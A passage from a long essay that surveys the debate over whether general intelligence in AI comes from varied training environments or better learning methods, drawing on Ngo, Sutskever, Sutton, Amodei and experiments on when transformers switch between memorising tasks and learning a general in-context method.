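A dolphin has no hands, so it gains nothing from understanding tools, however many neurons it has. Developers, however, can choose what an AI is able to do, and Ngo accepted that they can make some things easier. But he expected flexible tool use to be very hard to simulate, since even the best video games fell far short of it. He also thought that a system might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn to reason scientifically rather than just repeat known science.

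### Replies and concessions

Gwern replied in a comment below the essay that a lack of environments wasn't holding anyone back. Nobody had failed to master Go because they lacked a good simulator. Agents that struggled with a standard set of 57 Atari games didn't need hundreds more, and GPT-3 hadn't got through all of its training text once. Gwern doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem was thinking up harder tasks.

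Ngo conceded that the claim looked much weaker as a description of 2020, but said he was mainly concerned with the coming decades. As a test, he asked whether researchers would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. This is a better question than whether any unsolved tasks are left, because beating every remaining Atari game, for example, might not lead to general intelligence.

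Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that AI could skip some of evolution's hardest problems. Speaking and understanding speech are each useless without the other, so language may have been very slow to get started. An AI trained on human text doesn't have to invent language, and GPT-3 had already learned many human-like concepts from such text. Ngo agreed and edited the essay, but still thought it plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced real reasoning. Later reasoning models don't settle whether he was right, because developers also trained them with RL.

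GPT-3 had made Rohin Shah less confident in the hard paths hypothesis, but he kept part of Ngo's view. If networks trained to predict text turned out unable to reason, he would mostly blame the task, and he doubted that a somewhat better architecture would fix the problem. But he wasn't willing to say that larger models of the same kind would fail.

Ngo himself moved further, to a position not far from Gwern's. In a 2021 exchange, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether GPT-3 was just a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo now saw memorisation and general intelligence as two ends of a spectrum. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a network has to start understanding them abstractly and working out some parts from others. He admitted that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models. By 2022 he was telling Filan that scaled-up neural networks might reach AGI without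 a big change of approach.

He still expected rich artificial environments to be hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving one. Making a task harder may be easy, but that doesn't make the task useful for training. For example, a learner may get nothing from a bigger maze except practice at mazes.

GPT-3 showed that internet text was a much better training environment than Ngo had expected. One good environment doesn't show that good environments are common, so the hard paths hypothesis may still be true of environments in general. But if training on internet text leads all the way to general intelligence, the rarity of good environments would make little difference to when AGI arrives.

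### Letting an algorithm find the tasks

If good environments are rare and people are bad at recognising them, a program could search for them instead. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. It would have to learn the structure of its networks, learn the learning algorithms, and generate effective learning environments. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest of the three tasks and the least understood.

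Clune's main evidence is evolution, a very simple process that began with basic replicators and produced the human mind. He calls this the only approach that is certain to work, because it already has. The observer-selection argument applies here too, since one success shows that the approach can work but not how often it does. Clune treats this as an open question and hopes that AI-generating algorithms will help answer it by showing how often general intelligence emerges after narrow intelligence does.

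The computation required could also be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10^16. More efficient methods would need far less, since much of evolution's selection acts on traits like immune systems rather than intelligence, but they couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

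Clune belongs to a school of researchers who study open-endedness, the capacity of a system to keep producing new and interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, a less predictable artifact is always still to come:

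$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. Static on a television doesn't stay novel, because once a viewer has learned that it is random noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

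Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that open-endedness is "unlikely to arise for free" from training on ever larger datasets. High-quality human data may soon run out, and a learner that has absorbed a fixed collection of facts finds nothing new in it. To keep making discoveries, a system has to test its own ideas against evidence and choose what to learn next.

This argument is narrower than a rejection of the scaling hypothesis. Hughes and colleagues credit models trained on fixed data with significant progress towards AGI, but doubt that such training will also produce endless discovery, which they consider essential for superhuman intelligence. Open-endedness doesn't guarantee generality either. By their definition AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, yet it only played Go.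 Another DeepMind agent, AdA, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues blame the size of the network and the limited richness of the tasks, so even billions of generated tasks can evidently lack breadth.

### Ten thousand years of practice

Some of the people who now argue most directly for building more RL environments also sell them. Mechanize, for example, makes environments for leading AI labs. In a typical one, a model has to add a feature to a program or fix a bug, and the environment grades the result. The company's investors include Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview in which Amodei defended scaling. Mechanize would profit if labs decided they needed far more environments, so its forecasts call for some caution.

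Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, set out the company's case. They compared RL in 2025 with language models before GPT-3, when developers trained a general model and then painstakingly adapted it to each narrow task. The skills that RL produced didn't carry over well to new settings. They expected models trained on thousands of varied environments to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

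Barnett and colleagues estimated how much training this would take by asking how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of nonstop work. If labs used as much computing power for RL as they then used for pretraining, that would mean about a thousand times as much training, or 6,000 years of tasks, which Barnett and colleagues rounded up to 10,000. They estimated that the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* took about the same amount of human effort to make.

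Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so they proposed "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. The original program is used to check the model's version. The internet has plenty of software to copy, just as it has plenty of text, and copying a large program rewards a model for reading carefully, noticing its own mistakes and persisting through months' worth of work.

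Like Ngo, Barnett and colleagues think that the available environments produce narrow skills and that somebody has to build better ones. But they want to apply the scaling hypothesis to RL, using huge numbers of varied tasks made from material already on the internet, and they don't claim to know which tasks lead to general intelligence. Ngo's hypothesis explicitly covers environments made up of many separate tasks, so on his view 10,000 years of practice could still produce a very large collection of narrow skills.

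The figure of 10,000 years also comes from what labs could afford to spend, not from an estimate of how much practice general intelligence requires. The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3 was trained on text about nearly every subject people write about, while replication training covers software. Barnett and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that replication training would be the last step to automating all work, since a brilliant programmer isn't necessarily a competent manager.

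Building environments has since become an industry. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists Mechanize among many firms, some of which build copies of Slack, Gmail and other programs for models to practise on. This partly avoids the difficulty that Ngo saw in simulating physical tools, because software can serve as a flexible tool and is much easier to copy. But the range of tasks may be narrowing. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies once looked for general intelligence and now mostly pursue coding and AI research. If general intelligence needs varied tasks, focusing on those two areas is a risky way to get it, unless systems that are good at AI research work out how to build general ones.

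A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly dismissed the idea that better RL environments would push progress above its existing trend. Environments could still be important, since developers were presumably improving them all along, in which case the trend already includes the benefit.

### More tasks or new rules

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have confused three kinds of practice. Trajectory scaling is like a cook making the same dish a hundred times. Task scaling is like making a hundred dishes in the same kitchen. Environment scaling is like working in a hundred kitchens where the ovens, tools and ingredients all behave differently. Zhang, Kong and colleagues think that only environment scaling teaches an agent to adapt when the rules change.

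They define an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. The rules determine which states are possible, what actions the agent can take, what those actions do, and what observations and feedback the agent receives. A new goal under the same rules is a new task in the same environment. Rewriting the program creates a new environment only if an agent could detect the change by acting and observing the results. This definition clarifies Chollet's complaint that a new level of a familiar video game is only another sample of the same task.

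Zhang and colleagues' case for environment scaling is mostly conceptual. Practising many tasks in one environment improves an agent's average score in that environment. They regard general ability as a high average score across environments with different rules, after the agent has had some time to adapt to each. An agent can have a high average in one environment and a low average across many. But this doesn't show that varied rules are enough for general intelligence, or that a broad enough set of tasks under one set of rules could never produce it. Some of the researchers also work for DeepWisdom, an AI company.

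Zhang and colleagues accept several limits to their claim. Carefully made environments may be better than large numbers of generated ones, and an agent that will only work under one set of rules may just need more tasks. Agents trained in artificial worlds may also learn the quirks of those worlds and fail in real ones. They also accept that the real bottleneck may be how agents learn and adapt, though they think researchers would still need many different environments to develop better ways of learning.

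## The case that the learning method matters more than the tasks

Some researchers think the main problem is how networks learn, and that more or better tasks won't fix it. One is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

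### Ten thousand hours or a hundred

Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little effect on the economy. A programmer might ask a model to fix a bug, and the model would introduce a second one. When the programmer pointed this out, the model would apologise and bring back the first.

He guessed that developers are partly to blame. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, so they hardly have to choose. In RL they have to decide which environments to build, and because they also want impressive test scores at release, they take inspiration from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly, this raises their scores without making them much more useful. The gap between scores and usefulness hasn't entirely closed since. In late 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that he found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step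 back in many kinds of usefulness.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He and Patel agreed that the student with 100 hours would have the better career. Models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them.

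Sutskever's story is a good warning against judging intelligence by test scores alone. If two people do about equally well and one of them needed a hundredth of the practice, that person probably learns faster, and is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. But the comparison doesn't explain how to produce a faster learner. When Patel asked what the faster student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever said that some people just have "it". So we can't tell from the story whether more varied practice would have helped the slower student.

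Patel saw two ways to respond. Developers could add environments that reward other things, such as building a good application. Or they could look for a method that learns from one environment and gets better at others.

Sutskever thinks a better method exists because people seem to have one. Evolution might explain why we learn to see and move so easily, since our ancestors needed those skills for many millions of years, but it can't have prepared us for programming in the same way. He concludes that people may have "better machine learning, period". The argument is suggestive, though programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning and language. And if people do have a better learning method, evolution still had to produce it, perhaps in one of Ngo's rare environments. Sutskever hopes researchers can find the method without repeating that history.

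Sutskever wouldn't say what he thought the missing principle was, but he did describe one likely improvement to RL. A model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and in the simplest form of RL that one grade then applies to every step. A *value function* estimates along the way how well things are going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thought this would only make training faster, so it isn't the missing principle. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, his company had released no model, product or paper by mid-November 2026, so outsiders have little to judge.

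### Architecture or algorithm

Steven Byrnes had argued more specifically, in a 2020 discussion below Ngo's essay, that GPT-3 had the wrong architecture rather than the wrong environment. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that learns more from the same text than older designs did. It hadn't learned to reason from its training text, but Byrnes expected some future design to do so from the same text. He suspected that reasoning requires a system to build and test explanations while it runs, and that no transformer would do this at any size, though he wasn't very confident. Ngo agreed that better designs would be more powerful, but thought they would still learn mostly from the environment.

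The first reasoning models count against Byrnes's stronger claim, because developers kept the transformer and added RL. It's less clear whether their success came from better tasks or a better learning method, because RL gives a model new tasks and also changes how it learns from them.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, blames the learning algorithm for poor generalisation. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that will work best on other problems. When networks do generalise well, he credits researchers who kept trying designs until they found one that did. He said the field has "very few automated techniques to promote transfer", and that modern deep learning uses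 none of them. Training a network on something new can also destroy much of what it knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what the models had already seen. He added that some problems may have only one kind of solution, and that he doesn't count finding it as generalisation.

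That reply is a large concession to Gwern, who argues that enough varied data will rule out the narrow solutions until only a general method is left. If that happens, it hardly matters whether we call the result generalisation. Sutton's claim about gradient descent also seems too strong. A network large enough to memorise random labels can still learn from correct labels to recognise cats in new photographs, so something in ordinary training must favour solutions that carry over, at least to similar cases. Sutton could answer that researchers chose the network's design because it favours such solutions.

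### A world too big to teach

Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argued that no set of training tasks could prepare a system for the world. The world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains all the other minds. Any simulation is tiny by comparison, so Sutton called training on artificially generated data "a big mistake".

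Javed objected that people have to decide which artificial data is good. Suppose someone wants a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would first have to work out what data to generate, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The interviewer pointed out that some companies had trained self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that this took teams of engineers to correct the simulator whenever it didn't match the road.

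Sutton and Javed therefore want systems that keep learning after release. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. To let them change without catastrophic forgetting, Sutton would adjust how gradient descent updates each weight *w*:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here *L* is the loss, the fraction is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and α is the size of the step. In its simplest form, gradient descent uses the same α for every weight. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate α for each weight. Most would be tiny, so a new example would leave most of the network's knowledge unchanged. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and use training to find which are useful. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but Oak Lab has not yet built a system that proves it.

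Training can't cover everything in the world in advance, but general intelligence doesn't require practice at every task, and a network can still learn after its weights are fixed. Wang and colleagues trained a network on slot machines and froze its weights, and it still worked out which new machine was better. The open question is how far this kind of learning can go.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used the same idea to challenge the companies that build RL environments. He argued that teaching models Excel beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argued that her job contains many such small tasks, which differ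 between labs and from day to day, and that nobody is going to build a training program for each one. Patel has invested in Mechanize, and his argument doesn't serve that investment.

Patel considered two replies. The first was that teaching common skills once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them separately. He accepted this for tools like web browsers, but thought most jobs depend too heavily on knowledge specific to one company. The second was that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had worked on for decades without success.

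That answer looks weaker now. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. A system can evidently lack some human abilities and still solve problems that people couldn't.

### Amodei's reply

When Patel raised a version of Sutton's objection in *Dario Amodei*, Amodei admitted that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any person hears or reads. But he guessed that it probably didn't matter.

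Amodei's explanation is that a language model begins with random weights, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to its senses and muscles. Pretraining therefore has to do some of what evolution did for us and some of what we do by learning as we grow up. He places both pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Once trained, he says, models are very good at adapting to what they read in a context of up to a million tokens.

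Sutskever partly agrees that evolution gave people a head start. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that evolution had built in something like a value function, which pretraining might or might not supply.

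Amodei's comparison of pretraining to evolution is a good answer to the complaint that models need too much data. Evolution was very wasteful too, and that doesn't make people slow learners. But the comparison doesn't show that pretraining produces as good a learner as evolution did. To argue that, Amodei relies on how well models adapt in context after training. Patel asked why companies were still teaching models to use Slack if they adapt so well. Amodei answered only for Anthropic, which he said builds environments to make its models generalise.

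### Is generality the right target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, question whether AI should aim for general intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see which abilities we lack. On their view, Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary chess programs beat him easily.

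Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He and Elon Musk hold that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They would rather aim for a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, so they object more to the word "general" than to the ability most people in this debate care about.

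They also criticise models that predict one token at a time, because errors can build up. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, and no error is ever corrected, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model averages one error per thousand tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being flawless, and a text of 10,000 has less than one chance in 20,000. But models can notice and correct mistakes. Zvi reported that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. A model that can use such checks doesn't need to get everything right the first time.

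Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialisation with the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996. Take a finite set of inputs, each with a correct answer of 0 or 1, and let *F* be the set of all possible ways to assign those answers. A learner sees the answers for some inputs and has to predict the rest. For every possible learner,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\text{error}(f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

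where error(*f*) is the share of unseen inputs the learner gets wrong when *f* is the correct assignment. To see why, pick any unseen input. Of all the assignments that fit what the learner has seen, exactly half give that input a 0 and half give it a 1. Whatever the learner guesses, it is wrong in half of them. Averaged over every possible world, then, the cleverest learner does no better than a coin.

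But almost none of those worlds have any pattern. If each input is a string of 20 bits, there are about a million inputs, and listing all the answers takes about a million bits. Fewer than one in 10^29 assignments of answers can be described in at least 100 fewer bits than the full list. In a typical world of this kind, experience would be useless, so brains would not have evolved.

Our world has regularities, and the same arithmetic works for sheep and for money. A learner that favors simple patterns can do well on a huge range of tasks here, while doing badly only in worlds we don't live in. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar bias, since it gives simple environments more weight. General intelligence doesn't require beating all other learners on every problem, which is what the theorem rules out. How many useful tasks one method can handle depends on how much structure they share, which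 the theorem doesn't address.

A result from Dhar and colleagues depends on such shared structure. When a model trains on *n* tasks from one distribution, a standard limit on how far its error can exceed its training error becomes about √*n* times tighter, so a hundred tasks would tighten it tenfold. This guarantee doesn't cover tasks from outside the distribution.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. They doubt that an AI that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry will match a specialist at either task. That is plausible for two tasks with little in common, but a system that has learned multiplication to calculate wages doesn't need to learn it again to calculate floor areas. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, and point out that tasks can also compete for a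 network's capacity and cause negative transfer.

### Where the views part

Almost everyone in this debate wants both varied tasks and a good learning method. They disagree about whether varied training rewards a general method over a collection of special ones. Gwern thinks it does, once there are too many tasks for a network to store a separate trick for each. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is that most environments don't reward a general method, or that training can't find one. Sutton thinks that when both kinds of solution fit the training problems, which one the system learns depends on the algorithm.

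They also disagree about whether training can reach a general method in small steps that each bring some reward. Supporters of scaling expect large networks and enough data to make this possible. Clune would have a program search for tasks that lead to such a method. Sutton would change the learner by adding random units, so that it isn't limited to changes that help immediately.

Finally, Sutskever and Amodei disagree about how well networks generalize beyond their training tasks. A network can learn a method that works on every slot machine and still play chess badly. If Sutskever is right about current models, adding tasks would mostly improve their results on those tasks and close relatives, whereas Amodei's view implies that results would also improve on kinds of task that nobody trained them on.

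## When varied tasks make a network learn a general method

Suppose a network needs 100 units of capacity to memorise each task, and 50,000 units for a general method that works on all of them. With 200 tasks, memorising takes only 20,000 units. At 500 tasks the two need the same capacity, and at 5,000 memorising needs ten times as much as the general method. Gwern's argument that varied data leads to general methods relies on a difference of this kind.

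Repeating tasks doesn't increase the number of units needed to memorise them, so a million exercises drawn from 200 tasks still take 20,000 units. The size of the network also matters. A network with 30,000 units is too small to hold the general method, so it can only memorise 300 tasks and fail at the rest. One with ten million units could memorise 100,000 tasks, and will learn the general method only if training favours solutions that use fewer units even when there is room to spare.

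Longer training can also favour memorising, if memorised solutions are slightly more accurate on the training tasks. Suppose this extra accuracy is worth a thousandth of a unit per training example. With 1,000 tasks, the penalty for memorising is 50,000 units larger than the penalty for the general method, so the extra accuracy outweighs the difference only after 50 million examples. The network has the general method until then, but loses it if training continues.

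### Two ways to fit a line

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the crossing point in real transformers. Each of their tasks was a list of eight hidden coefficients, **w**. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers, **x**, and an output

$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

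where ε is random noise. It had to predict each output from the new inputs and the examples so far. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random from a bell curve. Every training problem used one of these tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. The researchers then tested the transformer on tasks that weren't in the set.

In a setting this simple, statisticians can work out the best possible predictions and compare them with the network's. The best predictor for the training tasks treats every problem as one of the *M* tasks in the set. It estimates the coefficients by averaging those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples:

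$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\left(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here *j* runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This predictor does badly on a new task because it can only mix old ones.

The best predictor for tasks in general is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that makes no use of the training tasks:

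$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}} = (\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

**X** holds the inputs of the examples, one per row, **y** holds their outputs, and **I** is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero, so that a few noisy examples don't distort it.

A transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks memorised them. With more tasks, it started to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, even though memorising always gives the lower training loss. More training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising predictor when there were few tasks, but more like ridge regression once the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. This happened even though the transformer saw each task almost 4,000 times in a standard run.

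Just above the threshold, the transformer did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising predictor still did much worse. So the transformer hadn't simply memorised so many tasks that any new one was bound to resemble an old one. The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks got more complicated, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. This partly answers Ngo's worry that developers can never train on anything near the full range of tasks they care about, since in this setting, at least, they don't need to.

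A small transformer switched from memorising to a general method somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 training tasks, and adding layers raised that threshold. So developers who make a network bigger without making its training more varied may get a better memoriser. Below the threshold, adding more examples of the same tasks made the transformer worse at new ones. Weight decay, which keeps pushing a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold, though the predictions also got worse.

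The new tasks all came from the same bell curve as the old ones, so this was a fairly easy test. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a harder one, with training tasks from only part of the space of linear tasks. If each task is a point on a globe, the researchers trained transformers on a region around the North Pole and tested them near the South Pole. When the region was small, the transformers learned a specialised method that failed there. Once it extended about 120 degrees from the North Pole, roughly to the latitude of southern Brazil, they could solve tasks across the whole globe. The threshold was about the same in higher dimensions. The transformers went beyond their training range, but on a globe that range already covers three quarters of the surface, and the new tasks were still linear regression.

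### Scrambled digits

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed up all the pixels with a random transformation and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might look like static and be labelled 7. A transformer saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

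When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them. It labelled the first image as accurately as the last, so it was learning nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, which did not help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, it improved from example to example on scramblings it had not seen in training.

After training only on scrambled digits, the network could even learn from other kinds of pictures. It saw 99 labelled images from a new collection and then labelled the hundredth. It was right 62% of the time on pictures of clothing and 53% on Japanese characters, compared with 51% and 38% for a network that learned from the same examples by gradient descent. On small colour photographs it was right only 19% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The learning method transferred to new kinds of images, but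 every task still involved sorting them into ten classes.

An ordinary network that saw one image at a time, with no labelled examples, never made this change. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has seen into a small working memory, scored 25% on new scramblings of the digits, compared with the transformer's 74%. Across several designs, Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of this memory predicted success better than the number of weights. This supports the researchers who put the learning method first, since the same varied tasks produced a good learner in one design and a poor one in another.

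Adding more tasks also slowed training. The loss typically stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, before it suddenly dropped. This flat stretch got longer as the number of tasks rose, and for some networks with very many tasks, the loss still hadn't dropped when training ended. The researchers could remove the flat stretch by using the same label order in part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first.

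### An ability that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a network can lose a general method after learning it. They trained transformers on 1,600 classes of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each problem had eight labelled images followed by one unlabelled image, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one. The transformer could copy the label from a matching image, which is a simple form of in-context learning. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could also memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

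To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues gave characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that only copying, the more general ability, would work. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and then slowly fell. The training loss kept improving, so it didn't reveal the decline. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, while an earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

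Making the network deeper didn't help. The ability faded more slowly when there were more characters, because each one then came up less often. It also faded more slowly when some characters were common and many were rare, as words are in ordinary language, though with an extreme imbalance the ability never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading altogether, but then the network learned few or none of the labels.

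Large language models do both, since they have memorised many facts and can also learn from examples in their input. Singh and colleagues didn't test such models, but suggest that the large and uneven vocabulary of language may be why nobody had reported the same fading in them. I would add that a model trained on most of its text only once has much less opportunity to memorise than a network trained on the same 1,600 characters for millions of steps. The risk of fading is probably greatest for small models trained for a very long time.

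### Why memorising can win late

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a network's behaviour as a mixture of the memorising predictor and the general one. After *N* steps of training on *D* tasks, the odds in favour of memorising are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

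ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, and the last term penalises memorising for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They chose the constants α, β and γ to fit the transformers' behaviour.

Early in training *N* is small, so the penalty outweighs the difference in loss and the network uses the simpler general method. As *N* grows, memorising's small advantage in loss adds up until memorising takes over. Adding tasks makes memorising more complicated and reduces its advantage, so the delay before it takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. With only three constants, the formula fitted the transformers' predictions very well in linear regression, a classification task and a game of guessing which balls would come out of an urn.

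Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, as if complexity were penalised less. Singh and colleagues had found the opposite, that widening the network slowed the fading. But the two groups widened different parts. Wurgaft's group enlarged the layers where transformers are thought to store facts, while Singh's group enlarged the channel that all the layers share, and suspected that this reduced competition between the two methods.

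The formula also casts doubt on the threshold. Raventós and colleagues reported that with enough tasks, further training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In the urn game, however, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. On their account, the threshold may just be the point at which the general method takes longer to fade than anyone has trained. They add that it could last forever if there were so many tasks that both methods made almost the same predictions. According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), memorising should in theory always replace the general method eventually, but in that paper's regression experiments, too, transformers above the threshold kept using the general method. The researchers couldn't explain why.

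Whether a network learns a general method and keeps it probably depends on two thresholds in the number of training tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each task was a different table of these probabilities. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the transformers memorised the tables. With between 94 and about 7,000, they first learned the general method of estimating the probabilities from the sequence they were given, but later switched to memorising. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last.

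The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms the general method before it memorises the tasks. The general method takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are, while memorising takes longer with more tasks. When the researchers slowed down the part of the network that learned the general method, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the network which table it was working on, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to be a limit on how many tables the network can store and use. Nobody trained a network for long enough to observe this limit directly. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how the time before fading grew, and a second method gave about 5,000.

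This suggests that size alone won't preserve a general ability, since a larger network can store more tables. Training on something as varied as the internet may preserve it, provided that the variety exceeds the network's capacity. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text, so we can't say which side of the upper threshold a language model is on.

### Four tasks may be enough

The number of tasks may be the wrong thing to measure. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the same regression problem with kernel machines, simpler learners whose behaviour mathematicians can largely predict. A kernel machine learns the simple parts of a solution before the complicated ones. It first predicts from the average of the training tasks, then learns how inputs and outputs are related in the examples, which is nearly ridge regression.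 It learns the finer details that distinguish one training task from another much later. On this view, the general method is an early stage in learning the memorised one.

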